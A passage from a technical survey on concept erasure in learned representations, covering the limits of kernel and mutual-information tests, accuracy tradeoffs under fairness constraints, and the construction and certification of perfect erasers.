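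Power fell as the dimension grew in each of their simulations with fair alternatives. These simulations used normal and Laplace distributions with a shifted mean, normal distributions that differed in the variance of one coordinate, and pairs of normal vectors with a fixed number of correlated entries.

The formulas for normal distributions show how large the effect is in 768 dimensions. The table gives the number of examples that a test using a Gaussian kernel of width √768 needs to detect the difference 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate.

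| Difference between the groups | Best adversary's accuracy | MMD² | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate's mean shifts from 0 to 1 | 69% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 300 |
| One coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 4 | 66% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 30,000 |

An auditor who knew which coordinate to examine, and whether to compare means or variances, would need about 25 examples per group in either case. The kernel test needs about a hundred times as much data to detect the difference in variance as the difference in mean, although the best adversary does almost equally well on both. This gap matters after linear erasure, which can leave differences in variance. Even so, 30,000 examples is far fewer than 10¹⁹⁴, because these leaks are much simpler than the worst smooth ones.

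### The width of the kernel

A common rule, the median heuristic, sets the kernel's width to the median distance between examples. For standard normal data, this distance grows in proportion to √d, and widths of this order give the largest MMD² in Reddi and colleagues' example with a shifted mean. In 768 dimensions, a width of 1 would reduce MMD² to about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Two typical examples are about 39 apart, so their similarity at that width would be about 10⁻³³⁴, which rounds to zero in double precision.

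The median heuristic is not always a good way to choose the kernel width. For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, it makes MMD² exponentially small in d. In simulations, the test had more power with widths proportional to d or d², but power still fell with dimension at every width tried.

Fine ripples, however, require a narrow kernel. Li and Yuan illustrate this with a standard normal distribution and one with half its probability in five narrow peaks. They also tested five variables, the last of which takes its sign from the product of the other four, much as the label does in the four-point example. In both experiments, the test's power with a few hundred examples depended strongly on the kernel's width.

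The two requirements conflict when data spread out in hundreds of directions, because no examples are close enough together for a narrow kernel to compare. Examples on a low-dimensional surface do have close neighbours. In Cheng and Xie's experiments with handwritten digits, kernels much narrower than the median distance between examples could perform better.

### Which differences such tests detect in high dimension

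When there are few examples in many dimensions, a kernel that can in principle detect any difference between distributions may detect very few. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) studies energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses ordinary distances. As the dimension grows while the sample size stays fixed, energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the variance summed over all coordinates.

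Distances in high dimensions are nearly all alike. If two groups have total variances T₀ and T₁, the average squared distance between points in the same group is 2T₀ or 2T₁. Between points in different groups, it is T₀ + T₁ plus the squared distance between the group means. If individual distances barely depart from these averages, comparing them can reveal little beyond the total variances and the distance between the means.

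Linear erasure removes the differences in means, so in high dimensions a test based on energy distance can detect only a difference in total variance. Chakraborty and Zhang cite a similar result for independence tests between two high-dimensional vectors, where distance covariance and HSIC detect only linear dependence between individual coordinates. A low HSIC is therefore weaker evidence of erasure in high dimensions, including for erasers trained to minimize it.

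Chakraborty and Zhang address this by dividing the coordinates into small groups and combining the distances within each. Their tests can detect nonlinear dependence within a group of coordinates, and the computation required grows only linearly with the dimension. But the choice of groups matters. If Z is the sign of the product of two coordinates, as in the four-point example, and these fall into different groups, neither group alone contains any information about Z.

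### Proving that information survives

Mutual information can measure both leakage and utility. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much of it a sample can establish. Suppose a method calculates a lower bound B from N examples, and for every distribution B is correct in at least 99% of samples. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 96%,

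B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy. In a sample of N draws from a distribution with a huge number of possible outcomes, outcomes with probabilities well below 1/N² will almost never appear twice. McAllester and Stratos replace these with a limited set of equally likely outcomes, so that the total number of outcomes is a fixed multiple of N². The new distribution's entropy is at most the logarithm of that total, or 2 ln N plus a constant. Samples from the two distributions have almost the same pattern of repetitions, so a valid method cannot give a larger bound for the original distribution.

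The theorem limits how large a lower bound on mutual information can be proved from a given number of examples. This hardly affects the measurement of leakage for a two-valued concept, because such a concept carries at most one bit and even 50 examples allow a lower bound of 18 bits. For such a concept, an auditor needs an upper bound on the leakage, which finite data cannot supply without assumptions.

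The limit matters more for utility. With 397,340 examples, no such method can usually establish more than about 44 bits of mutual information. An auditor would need about 9 × 10¹³ examples to establish even 100 bits. A text of 20 GPT-2 tokens can carry up to 312 bits, and an eraser that keeps all texts distinct preserves whatever information they contain. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) describe the same limit in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, where they say that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

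McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information, needs only a polynomial number of examples. They suggest estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, each measured by how well a trained model predicts the data. This can give realistic values when the information is large, but it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. An auditor can still estimate task accuracy and bounded reconstruction errors reliably in any dimension, because they are averages of bounded quantities.

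## What full independence costs in task accuracy

If a task label is statistically dependent on a concept, a representation that is independent of the concept cannot fully determine the label. In *Bias in Bios*, for example, a person's occupation is evidence about their gender, so an eraser that removes all information about gender must also remove some information about occupation.

### The bound for a yes-or-no task

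Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on this loss. Let the task label Y be 0 or 1, let the concept Z have two values, and let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, the shares of the two concept groups with Y = 1. If R is independent of Z, then every classifier built on R satisfies

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

Because R has the same distribution in both groups, the classifier outputs yes for the same share q of each. If the shares with the label yes are b₀ in group 0 and b₁ in group 1, the classifier must be wrong on at least |q − b₀| of group 0 and at least |q − b₁| of group 1. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|.

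With base rates of 30% and 70%, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more, regardless of the architecture or the amount of training data.

The bound is attainable. Suppose X determines both Y and Z, and let R take one of three values, "yes", "unsure" or "no". The table shows what percentage of each group an eraser can assign to each value.

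| | R = yes | R = unsure | R = no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, Y = 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Group 0, Y = 0 | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Group 1, Y = 1 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Group 1, Y = 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Both groups have 30% "yes", 40% "unsure" and 30% "no", so R is independent of Z. A classifier that predicts "no" when R is "unsure" makes no errors in group 0 and errs on 40% of group 1. If it predicts "yes" instead, the two error rates swap.

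The bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, a classifier that makes all its errors there has a 40% error rate in that group but a 4% error rate overall. Overall accuracy can therefore understate how much independence reduces accuracy for a minority group.

### When some leakage remains

If R still leaks, the shares of yes outputs in the two groups can differ by up to the total variation (TV) distance. The same argument then gives

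sum of the two error rates ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − TV

If two groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and the total variation distance between their representations is 0.1, then their error rates sum to at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. For a given classifier, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions can replace the total variation distance in this bound.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, and the concept is gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network for the task together with an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight in training. The last column is 0.197 minus the gap between men and women in the rate of yes predictions.

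| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in yes rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Error rises as the gap shrinks, as Zhao and Gordon expected. But the theorem does not require any increase here, because the original errors already summed to 0.275, more than 0.197. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the sum by only 0.020. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 but barely changed the gap, so that increase probably comes from the training method rather than an unavoidable tradeoff. The gap also describes only one classifier, and another adversary might recover more information about gender from the same hidden layer.

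### The frontier between task information and leakage

Between full independence and no erasure lies a range of compromises, which Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, described with mutual information. They assume in the main text that X determines both Y and Z. The most that an independent R can reveal about a yes-or-no task is then

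H(Y) − |b₀ − b₁| × H(Z)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and equally common groups, Y and Z each have one bit of entropy, so R can reveal 0.6 bits about Y. The three-valued eraser achieves this. It settles Y for everyone except the 40% marked "unsure", about whom it reveals nothing.

At the other extreme, an eraser that keeps all the information about Y must leak at least the mutual information between Y and Z, which is 0.12 bits in the example. Setting R = Y achieves this minimum and lets an adversary guess Z with 70% accuracy. Allowing this leakage preserves the 0.4 bits of task information that full independence would remove.

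A designer can reach any point on the straight line between these two extremes by randomly choosing which of the two erasers to apply to each input. An eraser is therefore suboptimal if it leaks more than the point on this line with the same task information. Zhao and colleagues show how to certify suboptimality from a sample when R takes few values. This is harder for a continuous R because one would have to rule out better task predictors that nobody has found, the same obstacle that prevents anyone from certifying erasure.

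Very small leaks can be easier to analyse. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) requires that no value of R changes the distribution of Z by more than ε, measured by a chi-squared distance. For small ε, the design problem is approximately quadratic, and in some cases it has a closed-form solution based on the largest singular value of a matrix and the corresponding singular vector.

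### Numerical tasks

When Y is a number, such as a salary, the difference in base rates becomes the Wasserstein (transport) distance between the groups' distributions of Y. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that if a prediction is independent of Z, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ W₂(μ₀, μ₁)

where e₀ and e₁ are the root-mean-square errors in the two groups and μ₀ and μ₁ are their distributions of Y. Matching each person's Y with their prediction is one way of transporting μ₀ into the distribution of predictions, at a cost of e₀. The predictions have the same distribution in group 1, so the journey can continue from there to μ₁ at a cost of e₁. The two steps together cannot cost less than the cheapest direct route.

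The two groups' mean absolute errors sum to at least the difference between their mean outcomes. If average salaries are 40,000 in one group and 50,000 in the other, the mean absolute errors sum to at least 10,000.

Zhao gives an example in which X has a standard normal distribution and is independent of Z, and Y equals a weighted sum of X's coordinates, minus 1 in one group and plus 1 in the other. The bound is 2, and predicting the weighted sum attains it, with an error of exactly 1 for everyone. None of this error comes from erasure, because X contained no information about Z to begin with. The bound applies to the total error, which can be much larger than the increase in error that erasure causes.

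Zhao also proved a version for noisy data and approximately independent predictions, but it subtracts twice the groups' unavoidable errors, so it can easily become uninformative. In experiments on a dataset of law students, increasing the penalty on group differences reduced the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions from 0.30 to 0.05, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. At an intermediate penalty, the error fell to 0.030, which Zhao tentatively attributes to the training method also making the predictor simpler.

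For squared error, Zhao and Dan's group also derived a formula for the whole frontier. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and Z, taken as positive, and let α be the share of Z's variance that R explains. For α up to ρ², the share of Y's variance that R explains is at most

(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

If Y and Z are jointly Gaussian and X determines both, a suitable weighted sum of Y and Z attains this limit. With ρ = 0.4, an R that explains none of Z's variance can explain 84% of Y's. Letting R explain 1% of Z's variance raises this to 91%, and at 16% R can explain all of Y's variance. The first small amount of leakage increases this share the most, because the gain grows with the square root of α.

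*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) gives a closed-form solution for the best eraser that a kernel can express, for each weighting of utility against leakage. The solution comes from an eigenvalue problem. To make this possible, the paper simplifies HSIC so that it applies nonlinear functions to the concept but not to R. If the simplified measure is zero, R has the same mean for every value of the concept.

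Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this amounts to full independence if R and the functions of the concept are jointly close to Gaussian, and acknowledge that otherwise it guarantees only equal means. A function of a two-valued concept, like gender, takes at most two values, so it cannot be close to Gaussian. For such a concept, their solution therefore guarantees only linear guardedness, although R can be a nonlinear function of X.

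### New populations and new tasks

Designers often do not know what task a representation will serve. McNamara, Ong and Williamson addressed this in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) by training an eraser without task labels. The eraser minimises the distance between R and X while making Z hard to predict from R. If R is independent of Z, demographic parity holds for every task, but only in the population where R and Z are independent.

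*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that no useful representation keeps this guarantee for every population. If a classifier on R does not give everyone the same answer, it must give a yes to some member of one group and a no to some member of the other. In a population made up half of people like the first and half like the second, everyone in one group receives a yes and everyone in the other a no.

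Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. A change in group sizes alone would not affect independence, which depends on the distribution of R within each group. The problem arises if the applicants from a group differ from that group's members in the dataset. Suppose the base rate in group 0 rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the three-valued eraser stays the same. If people with a given label are otherwise the same as before, R is "yes" for 50% of group 0 but still only 30% of group 1, and TV rises from 0 to 0.2.

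The proof allows the population to change arbitrarily. With smaller changes, the guarantee weakens gradually. If the distribution of X within each group shifts by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, the distance between the groups' distributions of R can rise by at most 0.1.

A second result concerns equalized odds, which requires that a classifier's false positive rate and false negative rate each be the same in both groups. Lechner and colleagues considered two yes-or-no tasks on the same population, where the two groups have different base rates for at least one task. They proved that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds on both for every classifier, unless the second task is the first with yes and no swapped.

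To see why, let Y₁ and Y₂ be the labels of the two tasks. Perfect accuracy means R determines both labels, so a classifier could output Y₂ as its answer to the first task. Equal error rates then require that, among people with a given Y₁, the share with Y₂ = 1 is the same in both groups. Using Y₁ as the answer to the second task gives the same requirement with the labels swapped. When all four combinations of labels occur, these conditions fix the ratios between their frequencies, so each combination must be equally common in both groups. This is impossible if the base rates differ for either task. A similar argument covers the cases where some combinations never occur.

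This proof relies on perfect accuracy and exactly equal error rates. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, studied approximate versions of these conditions for a fixed population. They proved that if R is nearly independent of Z and predicts a task well, then its predictions approximately satisfy seven fairness criteria, including equal error rates. Designers don't need to know the task in advance, but R cannot come close to meeting both conditions for a task whose base rates differ greatly across values of Z.

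Full independence does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. The three-valued eraser makes R fully independent of Z, but a classifier that predicts "yes" when R is "unsure" has a false positive rate of 57% in group 0 and 0% in group 1.

### When the bound does not measure a real loss

If the base rates are equal, Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero, but erasure can still reduce accuracy when one representation has to serve several tasks. In the four-point example, each coordinate has a base rate of one half in both groups, yet a perfect eraser can preserve full accuracy in predicting only one of them.

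The bound reflects this cost if we treat the pair of coordinates as a single label with four values. For labels with more than two values, the TV distance between the groups' distributions of Y replaces the difference in base rates. The two groups have no pairs in common, so this distance is 1, and the two groups' error rates in predicting the pair must add up to at least 1.

The bound also applies to errors measured against recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 70% of each group is qualified for a job, but biased assessors recorded four in seven of the qualified people in group 0 as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. Measured against these records, a classifier that identifies the qualified people perfectly has a 40% error rate in group 0 and none in group 1. Its combined error is exactly the minimum the bound allows, even though it makes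 no real mistakes. Zhao cites a proof by Blum and Stangl that under certain kinds of labelling bias, a constraint related to equal error rates can help recover the best classifier.

If the recorded difference is real, however, the predictions counted as errors are actually wrong. The theorem holds in both cases, so judging whether the lost accuracy matters requires knowing how the labels were produced.

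Designers can avoid the bound by requiring independence only within each task class. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) trained representations this way, with one adversary for people with Y = 1 and another for those with Y = 0. Every classifier built on such a representation has equal error rates in the two groups. Setting R = Y satisfies the condition with no errors. A constant R satisfies it too, so avoiding the bound does not guarantee an accurate classifier.

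The price is that R can still reveal Z through Y. To see how much, write P₁ and P₀ for the distributions of R among people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, which are now the same in both groups. In a group with base rate b, the distribution of R is bP₁ + (1 − b)P₀. Subtracting one group's distribution from the other's gives

(b₁ − b₀)(P₁ − P₀)

The TV distance between the concept groups is therefore the difference in base rates times the TV distance between the task classes. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.7, an R that separates the task classes perfectly gives a TV distance of 0.4 between the concept groups.

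If the base rates differ and R must also be fully independent of Z, this expression has to be zero, so P₁ = P₀ and R reveals nothing about the task. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this incompatibility and derives a frontier for representations that are only approximately fair. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness a designer has to give up for the same predictive signal.

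### Why linear erasure can avoid the cost

Linear erasure can leave a large TV distance between the groups, and the bound subtracts that distance. Suppose X = (Y, Z), the two groups are equally common, and the base rate of Y is 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. LEACE sets the second coordinate to 0.5 for everyone. It adds 0.2 to the first coordinate in group 0 and subtracts 0.2 in group 1, so both groups have a mean of 0.5.

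| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate of R in group 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| First coordinate of R in group 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A classifier that predicts yes when this coordinate is above 0.5 makes no errors in either group, whereas full independence would force the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.4. But all four values are different, so an adversary can recover Z exactly. TV is therefore 1, which makes the lower bound for approximate independence negative.

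After linear erasure, a linear task predictor's outputs are uncorrelated with Z, so under squared error it can explain at most 1 − ρ² of Y's variance, which is 84% here. Full independence limits any predictor, linear or not, to 60%.

The small drop in profession accuracy after applying LEACE to BERT vectors is weak evidence that full erasure would also reduce accuracy only slightly. The profession classifier may benefit from the same information about the concept that LEACE leaves behind and a nonlinear adversary could exploit.

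Zhao and Gordon's inequality can also reveal a leak, because it implies that TV is at least the difference in base rates minus the sum of the two groups' error rates. If the base rates are 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1, and a task classifier built on R errs on 5% of each group, TV is at least 0.3. An adversary can then use the classifier to identify the concept, guessing group 1 when it predicts a positive label and group 0 otherwise. This guess is at least 65% accurate when the groups are equally common.

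## What can be proved when the data distribution is known or restricted

A designer who knows the joint distribution of X and Z can calculate how much any eraser leaks without testing it on a sample. For this case, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives the maximum amount of information about X that a perfect eraser can keep, and constructs erasers that reach this maximum for some distributions.

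### The ceiling on what a perfect eraser keeps

The results rest on three main assumptions:

- The eraser takes only X as input, although it may also use random numbers.
- X has finitely many possible values, and more of them than the concept has.
- Each value of X occurs in only one concept group.

The paper defends the second assumption with the example of English word vectors, since there are finitely many English words. The third assumption is that X determines Z, so the eraser can look up the label instead of guessing it. This holds for biographies that contain pronouns, but not for résumés if a man and a woman could submit the same text.

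The measure of utility is the mutual information I(R; X), in bits. For any eraser,

I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z) − I(R; Z | X)

The first term on the right is zero if erasure is perfect. The last is zero because R depends on Z only through X. The middle term cannot exceed the entropy that X still has for someone who knows the concept, so

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

A perfect eraser reaches this ceiling exactly when R and Z together determine X. If X determines Z, then H(X | Z) = H(X) − H(Z), so the unavoidable loss is H(Z), which is at most one bit for a two-valued concept.

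In the paper's example, X has four equally likely values, so it contains two bits. One bit is the concept, which puts x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. An eraser that sends x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another keeps the second bit, and each output is equally likely to come from either group.

### The least leakage at a given utility

Between perfect erasure and none, Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, bounded the least leakage L(t) of any eraser that keeps at least t bits about X:

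max(0, t − H(X | Z)) ≤ L(t) ≤ t × I(X; Z) / H(X)

The lower bound follows from the same identity. At most H(X | Z) of the t bits can be information that Z does not already provide, so the rest must be information about Z. The upper bound comes from an eraser that outputs X with probability t/H(X) and a blank otherwise.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* at one point describes the upper bound on leakage as the minimum, but an eraser can leak much less. In the four-value example, the upper bound for one bit of utility is half a bit of leakage, while the true minimum is zero.

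Each bound is exact for some distributions. If X consists of Z and an independent part W, an eraser can match the lower bound on leakage by outputting either W alone or W and sometimes Z. If X is a function of Z, every bit that R contains about X is also a bit about Z, so the leakage matches the upper bound.

When the groups overlap, the upper bound still holds but may not be attainable. Suppose X and Z each have two values and agree 75% of the time. H(X | Z) is 0.81 bits, but a perfect eraser keeps no information about X. R's distribution in each group is a mixture of its distributions for the two values of X, in proportions of 3 to 1 in one group and 1 to 3 in the other. Perfect erasure requires these mixtures to be equal, which happens only if R is independent of X.

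Calmon and colleagues found the exact condition under which perfect erasure can keep something when X and Z have finitely many values. There must be a function of X, not zero everywhere, whose average is zero in every concept group. Such a function always exists if X has more values than Z, because it has to satisfy fewer equations than it has unknowns. The eraser then outputs a single random bit, and the function determines how far the probability of a 1 is above or below one half. For example:

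| Value of X | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Probability that R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 6/11 |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 1/11 |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 1 |

In both groups, R equals 1 with probability 1/2. If the groups are equally common, R keeps about 0.5 of the 1.6 bits of information in X. A perfect eraser that used no randomness could keep nothing here, because no single value or pair of values is equally common in both groups. Calmon and colleagues note that the result need not hold when X and Z have infinitely many values.

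### Groups with different distributions

A deterministic eraser can reach the ceiling only if every group has the same list of probabilities, in any order. The slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* show three groups of four representations, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in a different order in each group. The eraser gives one output to the three representations with probability 0.1, another to the three with probability 0.2, and so on. It keeps 1.85 bits, which is all of H(X | Z).

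For groups that differ, the paper chooses a target distribution Q for the outputs and spreads each group over the outputs so that it matches Q. A joint distribution of inputs and outputs that has the required probabilities for both is called a coupling. If P is the group's distribution, the information kept within the group is

H(P) + H(Q) − H(coupling)

The best choice is therefore the coupling with the lowest entropy. Finding this minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no efficient method always works unless P = NP. The paper uses a greedy approximation that other researchers have shown comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

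The paper leaves open how best to choose Q. It compares using each group's own distribution as Q with searching for Q by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next candidate. The groups' own distributions often did better than the search.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two equally common groups each have two representations, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 in group 0 and 1/4 and 3/4 in group 1. The ceiling is then 0.91 bits.

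| Target distribution Q | Bits kept |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 (as in group 0) | 0.66 |
| 1/4, 3/4 (as in group 1) | 0.56 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.91 |

The paper states that the ceiling cannot be reached when the groups differ, but the eraser in the last row reaches it. The paper's proof covers only deterministic erasers, and this one uses randomness and a third output.

The construction works for any finite distribution in which the groups do not overlap. For each group, the designer divides an interval of length 1 into segments, one per representation, each as long as that representation's probability within the group. The designer then cuts the interval into pieces wherever a segment ends in any group. To erase x, the eraser picks a random point in x's segment and outputs the piece that contains the point. Each piece has the same probability in every group, so R is independent of Z. Each piece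 also lies within a single segment in each group, so R and Z together determine X. Information theorists call the general principle the functional representation lemma. The NP-hard problem arises only if the designer fixes Q in advance.

### Bits about X and bits about a task

Mutual information measures how much R reveals about X, but not whether R reveals the part of X that a task needs. Suppose again that X = (Y, Z), the groups are equally common, and the base rate of Y is 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other. Each group then has one label with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7, so the two distributions are equal up to relabelling. The deterministic eraser that reaches the ceiling outputs whether a person has the more common label in their own group.

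This output is independent of Z and keeps 0.88 bits about X, the maximum possible. But half of the people with their group's more common label are in group 0 and have Y = 0, and the other half are in group 1 and have Y = 1, so R contains no information about Y. The three-valued eraser, which outputs "yes", "unsure" or "no", also keeps 0.88 bits about X, but 0.6 of those bits are about Y.

A designer therefore has to decide which representations should share an output, and cannot do so from their probabilities alone. The designer can also use task labels or the distances between vectors, which the barycentre solution minimises.

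### Experiments with known and estimated distributions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* first tests its erasers on synthetic three-dimensional points from two groups, with 10,000 samples per group and exactly known distributions. When the two groups' distributions were equal up to relabelling, the eraser's utility reached the ceiling with no measured leakage. When they differed, measured leakage was still zero, but utility fell below the ceiling. LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased the concept well but lost much of the utility.

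The paper then erases gender from GloVe vectors, which represent single words, and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. It measures utility by how well a neural network can reconstruct X from R. On both datasets, its method leaked less than the alternatives, with utility similar to that of the nonlinear ones. Toxicity predictions made from the erased comment embeddings depended less on religion, and their error rose only slightly.

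The guarantee does not carry over to these datasets because their true distributions are unknown. The researchers estimated them by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each example, and they suspect that this slightly reduced utility. Estimation can also cause leakage, because an eraser that matches the estimated distributions exactly makes R independent of Z only under those estimates, and density estimates in thousands of dimensions can be very inaccurate.

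### A hidden factor that is independent of the concept

Simai and colleagues make an assumption about how X arises, which avoids having to estimate its distribution. They suppose that

X = g(U, Z)

where U is a hidden factor independent of Z, and g gives different outputs for different pairs (U, Z). For finitely many values, this is equivalent to the earlier condition for a deterministic eraser to reach the ceiling. Since g never repeats an output, the groups do not overlap. Since U is independent of Z, every group has the same probabilities up to relabelling.

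Their model has two neural networks. An encoder computes R = r(X), and a decoder d tries to reconstruct X from R and the true concept. Training minimises the mean squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC between R and Z. The theorem describes the ideal outcome. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and R is independent of Z, then

I(R; X) = H(X | Z) = H(U)

and no other representation independent of Z keeps more information about X.

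The proof is short. By the identity at the start of this section, independence gives

I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z)

Perfect reconstruction means R and Z determine X, so the last term is zero. For any fixed value of Z, g is a one-to-one function of U, so X and U have the same entropy given that value. That entropy is H(U) because U is independent of Z.

The theorem assumes that the representation is independent of the concept, so no adversary can learn anything about the concept from it. The proof then shows that such a representation loses nothing except the concept. A designer can estimate the reconstruction error from new examples, but cannot certify independence from a finite sample without further assumptions.

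Simai and colleagues also explain why they do not follow Obliviator in measuring utility by the HSIC between R and X. Multiplying R by a small constant preserves all its information but pushes HSIC towards zero when the Gaussian kernel has a fixed width. Two representations can therefore have the same HSIC but contain very different amounts of information.

The decoder can also convert a representation from one concept value to another if it receives a different value of Z. Under the ideal conditions, the result is exactly g(U, z′), where z′ is the new value, provided that no relabelling of U's values preserves their probabilities. This requirement fails in the four-value example, where all the values are equally likely, so an eraser can pair x₁ with either x₃ or x₄ and the data do not show which is the right counterpart. Even when the requirement holds, U need not be meaningful. In the example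 with base rates of 0.3 and 0.7, conversion turns a person in group 0 with Y = 0 into a person in group 1 with Y = 1.

### Imperfect reconstruction and a dependent factor

To bound the effect of real decoders' errors, Simai and colleagues assume that a function h recovers U from X and Z, and that an error in X causes an error in U at most L times as large. If the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, applying h to the reconstruction recovers U with mean squared error at most L²ε.

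If U has finitely many values, at least Δ apart, choosing the value nearest this estimate gives the wrong one with probability at most 4L²ε/Δ². For example, if U has 1,024 equally likely values, L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error probability is at most 4%. By Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a limit on lost information, R then gives someone who knows Z at least about 9.36 of the 10 bits in U.

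This result does not require R to be independent of Z, so it does not limit leakage. For example, an encoder that copies X reconstructs it perfectly and erases nothing. Simai and colleagues do not prove a corresponding bound for a representation that is only nearly independent of Z.

They simulated violations of their assumption about U. U had three independent normal coordinates. They mixed the first with random noise and split the result into quarters to get four equally common values of the concept Z. A parameter α controlled the mixture, from α = 0, where U and Z are independent, to α = 1, where the first coordinate determines Z. A fixed random function then turned U and Z into a 16-dimensional X.

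At every α, a neural-network probe predicted Z from R at about the chance rate of 25%. The two coordinates of U unrelated to Z remained almost perfectly predictable from R, while the first coordinate became gradually less predictable as α rose. The mean squared error of converted representations rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, compared with about 1.5 when X was left unchanged. So the method degraded gradually in this simulation, although leakage was measured with only one kind of probe.

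Simai and colleagues state that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions. Reconstruction fell far short of them in their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The encoder compressed the model's final internal vectors to 512 numbers. Replacing the original vectors with the decoder's output raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.44 to 2,807. Perplexity rose similarly when the vectors were reconstructed without changing the concept.

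The concept in these experiments was whether a prompt was toxic. The prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so a representation that is independent of toxicity cannot fully preserve the topic.

### Few output values

A designer can restrict the eraser's outputs even without controlling how the data arose. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) allows only k different outputs. Its eraser is a decision tree that sorts inputs into k cells, using tests such as whether a person is older than 24, and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Training selects tests that predict the task label while mixing the concept groups within each cell.

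With so few outputs, the best adversary is easy to describe. For each cell, it guesses the group that has the larger share of its members there. The total variation distance is therefore

TV = 1/2 × Σ |P(cell i | Z = 1) − P(cell i | Z = 0)|

with the sum running over the cells. To obtain an upper bound from a sample, Jovanović and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the groups' overall shares and for their shares in each cell, take the worst case in every interval, and average over the cells. They divide the permitted 5% error probability among these steps. The bound then covers every possible classifier and requires no assumption about how X is distributed.

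The precision depends on the number of examples per cell, not on the dimension of X. Suppose R is independent of Z, and a designer has 10,000 labelled examples and knows that the groups are equally common. With 10 equal cells, the upper bound on TV is about 0.09. With 1,000 cells, it is about 0.9, which is almost useless.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the method by erasing sex from US income data and age from health records. Task accuracy with their most accurate representations was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than with the original data, and stronger erasure reduced it further.

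For one representation of the health records, the certified upper bound on TV was 0.391. A classifier trained for the task predicted yes at different rates for the groups, with a gap of 0.262. The researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all their gaps were below the bound.

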